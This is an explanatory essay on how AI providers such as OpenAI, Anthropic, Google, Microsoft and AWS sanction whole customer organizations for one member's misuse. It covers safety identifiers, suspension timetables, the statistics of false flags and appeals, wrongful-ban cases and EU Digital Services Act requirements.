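# Collective Sanctions Against Organizations Whose Members Misuse AI Models

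## What is a collective sanction on a customer of an AI provider?

Suppose a firm of 100 people buys access to an AI model, and one employee asks the model for help breaking into another company's network. The provider, which runs the model and controls access to it, forbids such requests, and its automated filters detect this one. The provider could block the employee, if it can work out who that is. Or it could cut off the whole firm, in which case 99 people who did nothing wrong would lose a tool that some of them need for their work.

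Cutting off the firm is a collective sanction, which is a penalty on a whole organization for what one or more of its members or users did. An individual sanction applies only to the person or account that broke the rules. The firm in the example is a customer organization, meaning the company, university or other body that holds the contract or account under which several people use the model. Misuse is any use of a model that breaks the provider's usage policy, such as committing fraud or getting help with cyberattacks or weapons.

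Providers sanction both individual users and whole organizations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recommends precautions in its developer guide *Safety checks* that help it "block individual end users, rather than blocking your entire org". *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, from Anthropic, which runs the Claude models, says that a person whose own account is in good standing can log in and find that their organization is "on hold" because of unusual activity.

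The idea of a collective sanction is much older than AI. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) analyzes it for criminal law. The paper starts from the standard economic model of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968. In that model, the state chooses how hard to look for offenders and how severely to punish them, and it never punishes anyone else. Dillbary and Miceli add a further choice, the size of the "punishment group", which can range from a single suspect to an entire population that contains the offender. On their account, punishing innocent people is often a choice by the enforcer, whereas earlier writers treated it only as an error to minimize. They also count informal penalties. Police who stop every driver at a checkpoint penalize all of them, even if nobody gets a fine. By the same reasoning, a provider that cuts off a firm's access to its model for a week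 while reviewing a case has penalized the firm, whatever the review concludes.

The comparison with criminal law is imperfect because in many of Dillbary and Miceli's examples, the members of the group are strangers who happened to be in the wrong place. Members of a customer organization share an employer or university, which gave them access to the model and can revoke it. Much of the case for collective sanctions on organizations depends on this difference.

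### Where a provider can cut access

A customer's software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Larger customers divide their accounts into compartments for different teams or products. OpenAI and Google call these projects, and Anthropic calls them workspaces. An organization can have 100 workspaces by default, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, and every request runs in exactly one of them. The organization may get its access through a reseller, which sells access to a provider's model with or without permission, or through a cloud platform, which offers many companies' models. In principle, a provider could apply a sanction at any of these levels.

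| Where access stops | Who loses it in the example |
|---|---|
| End user | The one employee |
| API key | Everyone whose software uses that key, which could be one person or all 100 |
| Project or workspace | The employee's team, or everyone working on one product |
| Organization | All 100 people, and the firm's own customers if it has built the model into a product |
| Reseller or cloud platform | The firm and every other customer that gets the model by the same route |
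| Corporate group | The firm, its parent company and its sister companies |

A penalty is most precise when it falls on the individual user, but the provider often knows least about individual users. If a firm has built its own software on the API, the provider receives requests and a key, which need not show which employee was typing. OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a stable code sent with each request that lets the provider tell a customer's end users apart. The customer makes the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that it no longer shows who the person is. OpenAI can then see that one user sent all the suspicious requests, but only the firm can match the code to a name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Anthropic also lets customers decide whether to pass on user IDs, and its *API Safeguards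 Tools* notes that Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely if they do.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organization may lose access after suspicious activity if it sends no identifiers for its users. If it does send them, the loss may be limited to the affected user. The customer also controls how well the identifiers track individual people. A blocked employee who can open a second account in the firm's software gets a new identifier, and for visitors who never log in, the customer may have only a session identifier to send.

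A provider can more easily tell employees apart when they use its own chat service, because each has a login, but a login is weak evidence of who someone is. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic asks only selected users for a government identity document.

API keys only sometimes identify an individual user. Some of Anthropic's keys belong to a named user and stop working when that user leaves the organization. Keys of an older type have no owner, so misuse through them can be traced only to a workspace. Google monitors use of its Gemini models at a similar level, by project. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, its staff may review a project that keeps showing suspicious activity, and the company stores prompts and answers for 55 days for this purpose.

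A provider can add up violations across an entire organization. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behavior across the whole API account. That total may look the same whether one employee broke the rules all week or 30 employees each broke them once. The provider also keeps less data on some customers. For customers with "zero data retention", OpenAI also screens individual requests as they come in and may stop them. An older version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* excluded customers with invoiced billing from prompt logging.

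Intermediaries can hide still more from the provider. A reseller may appear as one large customer with a strange mixture of traffic. Some intermediaries do pass user codes along, and Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows developers how to do so through the web-hosting company's gateway to other firms' models. When a model is sold through a cloud platform, the company that made it may neither see the evidence of misuse nor decide what to do about it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through a service called Bedrock. AWS stores some of that traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse and does not share it with the companies that made the models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account, and it may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer.

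For a corporate group, the useful evidence is in ownership records rather than in the traffic. Anthropic bars any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced the rule, which Anthropic adopted because companies from those regions had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule excludes whole groups, but it is not quite a collective sanction because it applies even if nobody in the group has misused a model.

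### From a warning to a closed account

The mildest penalty is a warning. OpenAI tells its users that a warning does not by itself suspend or close an account, but that continued violations may lead to suspension and closure. Google may begin with an email asking what the customer is trying to do.

The next measure is slower or more limited service. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs an additional check, then release or withhold it. This is hardly a penalty, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean the user has violated a policy. Google may limit how much a customer can use its API.

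A customer can also lose one model and keep the account. After repeated high-risk requests and a warning, OpenAI may stop an organization's access to a particular model. The effect on the firm depends on what it used the model for and whether another model can replace it. A provider can also suspend service temporarily or end it permanently. Google closes accounts only for serious violations and as a last resort, but the closure can extend to the customer's other Google services, and losing those would matter more to some firms than losing the AI model.

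The severity of a sanction is separate from its breadth. OpenAI can permanently block a single safety identifier, a harsh penalty on one person, and has told developers that it cannot currently unblock one. Taking one model away from the whole firm for a week is milder for each employee but affects 100 of them. People arguing about collective sanctions can easily confuse the two and assume that cutting off an organization always means expelling it forever.

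### What the organization knew

The same forbidden request can come out of three quite different situations.

The organization may direct the misuse itself, as when a company sets up a foreign subsidiary to get around a regional ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations, surveillance and illicit distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers without permission). Such activity is hard to picture as one employee's lapse, although some of it may come from loose groups or lone operators. When the organization is the offender, cutting it off is close to an ordinary punishment of the guilty party. Staff who had no part in the scheme still lose their access, but few people would say the provider had picked the wrong target.

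An organization may also tolerate or neglect misuse by its members. A manager may have ignored warnings, or nobody at the firm may ever have looked for misuse. Such an organization lacks internal policing, which is the work of preventing, detecting, reporting and punishing misuse by its own members. The steps are often mundane. Anthropic suggests that customers who build on its API give each user an ID, require people to sign up, make sure they understand which uses are permitted, and warn, slow down or suspend those who break the rules repeatedly. The threat of losing access gives a firm that has done none of this a reason to start.

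Finally, the organization may have had no way of knowing about the misuse. An employee with a clean record might secretly use the model for a crime once, or the culprit might not belong to the organization at all. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how an intruder who has taken over a customer's AWS credentials can send prompts to models on Bedrock, or sell that access to others, while the customer gets the bill. OpenAI distinguishes restrictions that follow a suspected break-in from its safety suspensions. A penalty may still stop the intruder, which is a good reason to freeze the account temporarily, but it will do little to improve the firm's conduct if the firm was already taking reasonable care.

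The hard questions about collective sanctions mostly concern neglect and ignorance, and the boundary between them is unclear. A stranger might get a firm's API key because an employee pasted it into public code, which suggests carelessness, or because a skilled intruder stole it from a well-run network, which does not. The provider may see much the same traffic in every case, so it has to infer the firm's part from other evidence, such as whether anyone answered the warning email and whether the requests stopped afterwards.

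### How many accounts get banned

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, which give some idea of the scale of enforcement. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and a later edition, Anthropic (2025), showed that the total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the next update, Anthropic (2026), reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

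These totals count accounts, so readers cannot work out from them how many organizations Anthropic cut off, or how many blameless people lost access as a result. One person can open many accounts, and hundreds of people can use one organization's account. The totals also include bans unrelated to fraud or weapons, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for being created in a location it does not support. The two 2026 editions mention these grounds alongside the usage policy, while the two 2025 editions mention only the usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of violation.

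Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a disclosure document called an S-1. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the filing that customers whose use violated the company's rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure does not separate individuals from organizations either, but it does show that strict enforcement costs the provider revenue. A provider might therefore be most reluctant to sanction its biggest customers.

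Whether the provider in the opening example should cut off the whole firm depends on four questions. The first is whether the threat of losing access would have made the firm watch its staff more closely. The second is what errors the provider might make, including false positives, which are cases wrongly flagged as misuse. The third is whether a cutoff is fair to the other 99 employees. The fourth is how a cutoff affects misuse, because an employee who loses access through the firm may carry on with a personal account or another company's model. AI providers have published rules and totals but little evidence on any of the four, so most of what follows about how organizations and their members respond comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments and older industries.

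## When do AI providers cut off a whole organization?

OpenAI has published a timetable for cutting off an organization. It added the procedure when it released GPT-5, along with classifiers, which are automated filters that assign each request a risk level. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5.

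OpenAI does not say in its guide how many high-risk requests count as repeated, or whether it counts them outright or as a share of the customer's traffic. If it uses a fixed count, large customers will reach it more often simply because they have more users. OpenAI tells developers that some of their users will probably try to break the rules eventually. If one user in 10,000 tries to get weapons information in a given year (an invented figure), a product with 5,000 users has about a 39% chance of attracting at least one such person that year. With 50,000 users, the chance is over 99%, even if the company that runs the product is just as careful. However, OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep its thresholds secret, since a patient offender who knew the number could stay just below it.

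### What the safety identifier changes

If a customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block a single user instead of the whole organization. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier gets an error. It currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, but warns that the criteria may change. If violations keep coming from the same customer, OpenAI may still cut off the whole organization.

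Under its cybersecurity rule, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a whole organization that sends no user identifiers once suspicious traffic passes a threshold. The rule covers the API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, its system for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings only for when it suspends a single identified user. It is unclear whether an organization without identifiers can count on the same review before it loses access to the model.

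The two procedures also use seven days in different ways. Under the GPT-5 procedure for suspected weapons research, the customer usually has seven days to stop the requests before it loses anything. Under the cybersecurity rule for suspected hacking, seven days seems to be the length of the suspension itself, because OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends".

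OpenAI does not keep the prompts and answers of customers with zero data retention, but it applies the same thresholds to them and can cut off either one identifier or the whole organization. It also runs extra checks on their individual requests, which can stop an answer partway through. These customers may get less help finding the culprit. For some flagged requests, OpenAI issues a safety alert with the request's ID and usually a short reason, but it leaves the reason blank for requests under zero data retention. A customer that keeps its own logs could still match the ID to a user.

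### A tutoring app with 5,000 users

A company might run a tutoring app on GPT-5 for 5,000 students. One of them might spend several evenings asking how to make a chemical weapon and present the questions as chemistry homework.

Suppose the company sends no identifiers. All the students' requests reach OpenAI under the company's account, so OpenAI can see that somebody is asking for dangerous information but has no reliable way to tell who. It returns errors and sends the warning email. The company has about a week to find the student in its own records, which is easy if it logged each prompt with a username and may be impossible if it did not. If the company finds and removes the student, the requests stop and the other students are unaffected. If nobody reads the email and the student continues, the other 4,999 students lose their tutor too. The company might be able to restore the app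 with another model, since at this stage OpenAI withdraws GPT-5 but does not necessarily close the account.

Now suppose the company sends a code made from the student's email address with each request. OpenAI can see that all the suspicious requests carry the same code and blocks it. The other students notice nothing, and the outcome no longer depends on whether someone at the company reads an email in time.

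The student may come back, though, by using a second email address to get a second code. If this happens several times, the violations may add up to a case against the company. The company can make returning harder by tying accounts more closely to real people. OpenAI suggests that developers require users to register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or Facebook account, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. A tutoring company can't reasonably ask schoolchildren for credit cards, but it could base the codes on school enrolment records, which are harder to duplicate than email addresses.

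The company can also get the identifiers wrong. They do not carry over from one OpenAI interface to another. If the app later adds a spoken tutor, which would use a separate interface for live audio, its developers have to send the identifiers there too, or the student's spoken requests will arrive without one. Also, if a class of 30 shares one login, all 30 students have the same identifier, so blocking one offender blocks the whole class, a small collective sanction that neither OpenAI nor the company intended.

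If the student had instead asked for help with malware, and the app ran on a model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyber risk, OpenAI would not promise the company a week's grace. Without identifiers, the company might lose the model for all 5,000 students before it could look for the one responsible.

### Anthropic's account-wide warnings

Anthropic has published less about its procedure. It does not disclose the thresholds for its account-wide warnings or specify a deadline for fixing the problem. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause of Anthropic's usage policy under which the company may "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a customer's access after a violation. Throttling means slowing down or limiting a customer's use.

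A tutoring company that built its app on Claude could also send user IDs, but Anthropic presents them as an aid to detecting misuse, whereas OpenAI explicitly says they may narrow a suspension. Anthropic may well limit its sanctions the same way in practice, but the tutoring company would have less in writing to rely on. Anthropic also suggests that developers make misuse harder by limiting users to a set of prepared prompts or restricting Claude to a particular body of material. For a tutoring app, that material might be the course textbook, though the tutor would then be less flexible.

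Anthropic is more explicit about what members can do when their organization is on hold. Any member in good standing can log in and click a button to request a review, so employees who did nothing wrong don't have to wait for an administrator to challenge the decision. However, they may have little to say in a challenge if they don't know what their colleague did. Anthropic's stated reason for a hold is unusual activity, which is broader than misuse and could presumably include a stolen password.

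### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The big cloud companies also hold customers responsible for what their users do. AWS makes customers responsible for what their end users put into Bedrock and for what the models generate. Google Cloud's October 2025 terms require customers to ensure that their end users comply with the agreement (Google Cloud, 2025). Microsoft requires customers to use access controls and strong user authentication, so that they at least know who is using the service.

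Providers differ in how long they give a customer to fix a problem. The AWS details below come from ConductAtlas, which reproduces AWS's clause on prohibited content. The Microsoft details apply to Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

| Company | What it may suspend | Time to fix the problem | When it may act sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | All or part of the customer's use | 24 hours from Google's request | To protect the service or other customers, to obey the law, after a suspected break-in, or if the customer breaches certain restrictions |
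| Microsoft | Access to Azure OpenAI resources or capabilities | No fixed period, but typically a chance to explain or fix it | Severe or recurring abuse |
| AWS | Access to the content, or services | Two business days | Illegal content, a threat to the services, or a government order |

A violation by any end user starts Google's 24-hour period, but Google may also suspend a customer immediately for breaching the restrictions in its contract. One of those restrictions forbids customers to allow end users to violate the acceptable use policy, so whether a customer gets the 24 hours may depend largely on what it means to "allow" misuse. A tutoring company that ignored a student's prohibited requests for months plainly allowed them, but a company that didn't know about them could argue that it did not.

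A suspension at Google can also cut off much more than an AI model. When Google suspends a project, everything the customer runs in that project stops. If the tutoring company keeps its website and student records in the same project as its AI tutor, it could lose all three at once. If Google suspends a billing account, every project billed to it goes down.

Even suspending one person can cut off a whole organization. When Google suspends the only owner of a project, it suspends the project too, and it marks the project for deletion if the suspension lasts nine months. Google Cloud advises customers to give every project at least two owners. A small company that overlooks this advice could lose its whole service over one employee's conduct.

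To get a project back, a Google Cloud customer has to explain what caused the problem and what it has done about it. Google also asks whether the behavior was intentional and whether an intruder had compromised the project. These questions should help Google tell an organization that directed the misuse from one that neglected it or knew nothing about it. But Google relies partly on the organization's own answers, and a customer at fault has an incentive to blame an intruder.

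Microsoft's published system scores patterns of use, with higher scores for more frequent or more severe harmful content and for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Software usually does a second check, and sometimes staff do, before Microsoft emails the customer. Microsoft then expects the customer to stop the abuse and take steps to prevent a repeat. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that its detection may then be less accurate.

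Microsoft applies this monitoring to a resource, which is one installation of the service within a customer's account. It has also offered a tool that identifies individual users who may be abusing the model, provided the customer sends a code for each user. The tool is separate from Microsoft's own abuse monitoring, and the customer gets the report and decides what to do about the user. Much the same information could persuade OpenAI to suspend one person, but Microsoft has not said that it will use it to narrow its own sanction.

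Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, complained that Microsoft had blocked the entire resource of a platform where medical students uploaded study material, some of it containing explicit medical terms. Alvarez had expected Microsoft to refuse only the offending request. This is the customer's account, and Alvarez was only guessing that the students' material had triggered the block.

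Amazon's two business days apply to removing prohibited content, such as a file on a website. Once a model has answered a dangerous question, there is nothing left to remove. Bedrock's rule is probably more relevant to AI models, because under it a customer that does not answer AWS's email risks suspension. AWS also encourages customers to look for misuse themselves and recommends extra checks on what users type, which can identify problematic users early.

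### Special access to cyber and biology models

Security researchers and biologists often have good reasons to ask questions that providers normally block. OpenAI's program for security researchers, called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, has two access levels, Blue and Red. Blue approval applies only to a specific person or service, in a specific workspace or organization's API project, using a specific model and product. Red requires separate approval. OpenAI also requires customers to set up a list of permitted network addresses before sending requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model.

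Such narrow approvals should make narrow sanctions easier. OpenAI could withdraw one project's special access and let the rest of the organization keep using the ordinary models. OpenAI does not say in its cybersecurity guide whether an organization would lose its other approvals because of misuse in one approved project.

An organization's standing matters more in biology. OpenAI says eligible researchers at approved organizations may be able to apply for Trusted Access. Even a careful researcher therefore needs an approved employer, and if OpenAI withdrew a university's approval because of one laboratory, the others would presumably lose their special access too.

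Google has added rules for what it calls "Advanced AI", a group of powerful models from other companies. The group includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models. The rules also cover some other Claude models, but only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Before a project can use any of these models, someone with the authority to bind the organization must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. A reseller must impose equivalent duties on certain customers and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

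The organization mainly accepts closer monitoring. With ordinary Gemini models, Google may log prompts that look suspicious, and it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default. With Advanced AI, it stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic, which lets Anthropic see misuse that it may miss when AWS does the monitoring. The penalties are the same for both groups of models. Google may ask for an explanation, and may suspend or terminate access if the customer does not address the problem or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

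Providers do not always apply more human review to riskier models. Google offers a version of Gemini 4 Argon with more permissive rules for cybersecurity work, and Google may log everything customers send to that version. But the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and Google exempts customers with a master agreement from human review by default. The customers with the most bargaining power may therefore get a more permissive model without anyone at Google reading their prompts.

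Providers can also check who is behind an organization. OpenAI asks some customers for business records, such as a registered address and a tax number, and some individuals for a government identity document. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organization. This limit makes it harder for someone to bring a banned company back under a new name, at least for products that require verification.

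### What providers publish about the results

None of these five companies appears to publish how many organizations it has suspended or the rates of misuse before and after a suspension. Anthropic's totals of banned accounts come closest, but they do not separate organizations from individuals. Outsiders can read the threats that providers make to organizations, but they cannot tell how often providers carry them out or whether the threats reduce misuse.

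OpenAI could help answer the second question by reporting how many warned organizations stop sending high-risk requests within the usual seven days, while they still have access, and whether those with safety identifiers do better than those without. Counting misuse before and after a suspension would not settle the question, because the count falls to zero once the organization can no longer use the model.

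Those figures would also need careful interpretation. Organizations get warnings when their traffic is unusually bad, so some would improve even if OpenAI did nothing. Companies that send identifiers probably also monitor their users more closely in other ways. A better test would compare customers just above the warning threshold with customers just below it, because the two groups should be similar apart from the warning. OpenAI presumably already has the data to do this, but outside researchers do not know where the threshold is.

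## What happens when the provider gets it wrong?

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, from Claude, disabling more than 60 accounts at once. In an email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic blamed "a high volume of signals associated with your account" and said its team had reviewed them. It did not name the rule that Belo had supposedly broken. Belo could appeal only through a Google form.

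Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that staff had lost their conversation histories and integrations with other software. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours, and Molina wrote that "apparently, it was a false positive". Anthropic also sent Belo a short apology that gave the same explanation, according to index.vn's *Argentine fintech Belo suffers disruption*. By then the complaint had spread widely, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the appeal or the bad publicity led Anthropic to reverse its decision.

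It's also unclear what kind of error this was. The filters may have wrongly flagged ordinary work, since a financial company could have good reasons to ask about fraud or money laundering. Or one employee may have broken the rules, but not badly enough to justify cutting off everyone else. A provider could make that second mistake even with a perfect filter. Human review evidently did not prevent the error, perhaps because the reviewers worked from the same flagged material as the software and knew little about Belo's business.

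One Monday, staff at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. An employee, alpinisme (2026), described the suspensions on the discussion site Hacker News in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, first giving the number of users as about 70 and then correcting it to 110. Each email had a link for a personal appeal, so alpinisme at first assumed that the ban was individual and tried to remember what could have caused it. Messages on the company's Slack then showed that everyone had received the same email. The administrators had received no warning either. A day and a half later, the company still had no reply, and alpinisme wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had triggered the filters.

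This description comes from one employee and ends before Anthropic responded, so somebody at the company may in fact have broken the rules. Even then, the ban's effect on the company's separately billed API account would be troubling. The API keys kept working, and Anthropic even sent a renewal bill, but the administrators could no longer see the account's usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If the culprit had been using the API, the ban would have locked out the people best placed to find them without cutting off the culprit's access.

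### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation of either case, although alpinisme mentions an Anthropic employee who joined the discussion under Molina's post. Anthropic has since changed its appeal process. In April 2026, both companies had to use a Google form that asked for a name, two email addresses and a message. Now a banned user logs in to reach the appeal form, and the screen lists every organization on hold, which would have made alpinisme's case less confusing. The two cases may have prompted the change, but Anthropic does not give a reason for it. It still warns that replies are slow. Banned users can also export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. It is less clear whether an organization on hold can do the same.

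How quickly a customer gets an answer may depend on its contract. Anthropic offers no telephone support, and only owners and administrators on qualifying Enterprise plans get priority in a business-critical outage, according to Anthropic's *How to get support*. The agricultural company was on the cheaper Team plan.

Molina advised other companies to use more than one AI provider. He also said in Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) that staff then have to learn each system and integrations become harder to maintain. Belo had reportedly prepared to move to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, if the problem dragged on. Wrongful cutoffs therefore cost money even at some companies that never suffer one, because they will pay for a backup. Backups may also weaken the sanction, because a company that can switch to another model within an hour has less reason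 to fear losing the first one, and so less reason to watch its staff.

### Why large customers get more false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 0.1% chance of a false flag in a given period, independent of the others. The chance that none of a customer's *n* accounts is falsely flagged is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 5.8% for a company with 60 accounts, like Belo, and 10.4% for one with 110. For a company with 1,000 accounts it is 63%, even if nobody there has done anything wrong.

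A provider that cut off an organization after a single flag would therefore eventually cut off most of its large customers. It could instead wait for several flags or look at the share of accounts flagged. The table gives the chance that each rule cuts off a completely innocent customer in one period.

| Rule for cutting off the organization | 60 accounts | 110 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
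| One flagged account | 5.8% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Three flagged accounts | 0.003% | 0.02% | 8% |
| More than 1% of accounts flagged | 5.8% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Waiting for three flags protects small customers very well, but a company with 1,000 accounts still has an 8% chance of losing access because of false flags alone, and one with 10,000 accounts would be almost certain to lose it. A rule based on the share of accounts flagged is too strict for small companies and too lenient for large ones. At a company with 60 accounts, one flag is 1.7% of the total, so a single error is enough to cut off access. A company with 1,000 accounts could have ten real offenders and stay within the limit, and it could raise the number allowed by opening unused accounts.

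Both rules treat a request for help with spam the same as a request for help with a biological weapon. A provider could give more weight to serious requests and act on the worst of them after one flag, since waiting for two more could be dangerous. That brings back the problem in the first row of the table, unless the filter for serious requests makes far fewer mistakes. If its false-flag rate were 0.001%, a company with 1,000 accounts would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm. The provider could also suspend only the flagged account while somebody checks, which would stop the suspicious requests without affecting the other 999 people.

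When an offense is rare, even a filter that clears 99.9% of innocent users can flag mostly innocent people. If one user in 10,000 asks for weapons information in a year, and the filter wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 over the same year, then 10,000 users will produce about ten false flags and at most one true one. A provider that treated each flag as proof would be wrong about roughly ten of every 11 people flagged.

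The assumption that flags are independent is the weakest part of this arithmetic. People at the same company do similar work and ask similar questions. If a filter misclassifies questions about fertilizer as questions about explosives, it may flag 20 people at an agricultural company in one week, and the company would fail both the three-flag rule and the 1% rule. The "high volume of signals" at Belo could have been this kind of error, though it could equally have been one very active account. Requiring more flags protects well against random mistakes but does little against a mistake that the filter repeats. To catch a repeated mistake, somebody who knows what the company does has to read a few of the flagged requests.

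A provider's faults can also affect many accounts at once. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status page, records that OpenAI wrongly suspended some users' accounts on June 5, 2026. OpenAI identified a problem within an hour and closed the incident after two hours and 42 minutes. It did not attribute the suspensions to suspected misuse. Still, OpenAI could see the error as a single fault and reverse it for everyone, whereas Belo had to argue its own case through a form.

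### Why the appeal figures are not an error rate

Anthropic publishes how many banned users appeal and how many of them succeed. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
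| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Only 3.5% of the accounts banned in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal, and those who appeal are not a random sample, so we can't conclude from appeals that Anthropic wrongly bans about one account in ten. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers, who can simply open another account. But some innocent people don't bother, and some guilty people appeal because they have nothing to lose.

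The two simplest assumptions about users who did not appeal give very different estimates of how many accounts Anthropic wrongly banned. If all of those users were guilty, the number is about 42,000, or 0.4% of the total. If they were innocent as often as those who appealed, it is about 1.2 million. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decides every appeal correctly, but its reviewers may reject some innocent people and may let some offenders back in because the offense was minor.

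The success rate of appeals tripled between the two latest periods, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Anthropic's filters may have become less accurate as the number of bans rose. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or better at spotting mistakes. The mix of bans may have changed too, and a ban for signing up from the wrong country could be easier to overturn than a ban for fraud. Anthropic may also decide some appeals in the period after it receives them, which could affect the rate.

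Belo lost access within the latest period, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic counted this as one ban or as more than 60, or whether the restoration appears among the 42,000 reversals. The best way to find an error rate would be to have people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. For organizations, the reviewers would need to decide whether any misuse took place and whether it justified cutting off everyone.

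### When the customer is the victim

Sometimes a filter correctly flags a request as misuse, but the organization whose account was used isn't responsible. An API key works for anyone who has it. Microsoft alleged in a US lawsuit filed in December 2024 that a group had stolen API keys from several of its customers and used them to generate images that broke its rules, so the misuse came through the accounts of companies that had no part in it.

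Safety identifiers do little to help here. The customer's own software adds the identifier before it sends a request, so a thief who uses the key directly can leave the identifier out or make one up. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rule, a customer that sends no identifiers risks having its whole organization suspended, so a thief's requests could conceivably get a company suspended even if its own software always sends them. But a missing identifier could also be a useful clue. If a customer has sent identifiers with every request for a year and thousands of requests suddenly arrive without any, theft is a more likely explanation than an employee's misconduct.

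When a key is stolen, the provider should quickly disable only that key and tell the customer, which can issue a new one and look for the leak. A stolen password calls for much the same response, with a new password and a check on where the intruder logged in from. In both cases, the administrators need to keep their access so they can read the usage records and replace the credentials. At the agricultural company, the administrators were locked out while the keys still worked. If a thief had been using one of those keys, the thief could have continued at the company's expense.

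Collective sanctions also give outsiders and angry employees a way to harm a company deliberately. Hacker News user Alpinisme worried that a disgruntled employee or an incompetent intern could get the entire business cut off from Claude, and another user called it a new "attack vector" to ask a chatbot forbidden questions until the provider bans the company. A competitor could try this from outside by signing up for the company's own AI product. None of these people could get the company banned if the provider blocked only the account that asked the questions. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a customer of an AI provider, but it would take little effort to try and would look to the provider just like ordinary misuse.

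A customer can hardly prove it was the victim if it doesn't know what the provider saw. It needs at least the time of the requests, the key or account that sent them, and the kind of rule they broke. Belo could have searched its own records in an afternoon with those three facts. A provider has some reason to withhold details that could help an offender avoid its filter, but the time and the key reveal very little about how the filter works.

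### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, requires some online services to explain their decisions. It protects companies as well as individuals, but only those in the EU, so it would not have helped Belo's staff in Argentina.

Article 17 of the act covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service suspends an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms, it must give specific reasons no later than when the restriction takes effect. These must include the facts it relied on, the law or contract term at issue, any use of automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. Anthropic's email to Belo mentioned automated detection and a way to appeal but gave no facts and cited no particular rule, so it would probably not have met these requirements if Article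 17 had applied.

The act adds duties for online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, as social networks do. Most small companies are exempt. A platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and it can't rely on software alone to decide complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body.

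Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. A platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were, and the user's intentions where it can identify them. It must also describe this policy in its terms, with examples, though it need not publish an exact threshold.

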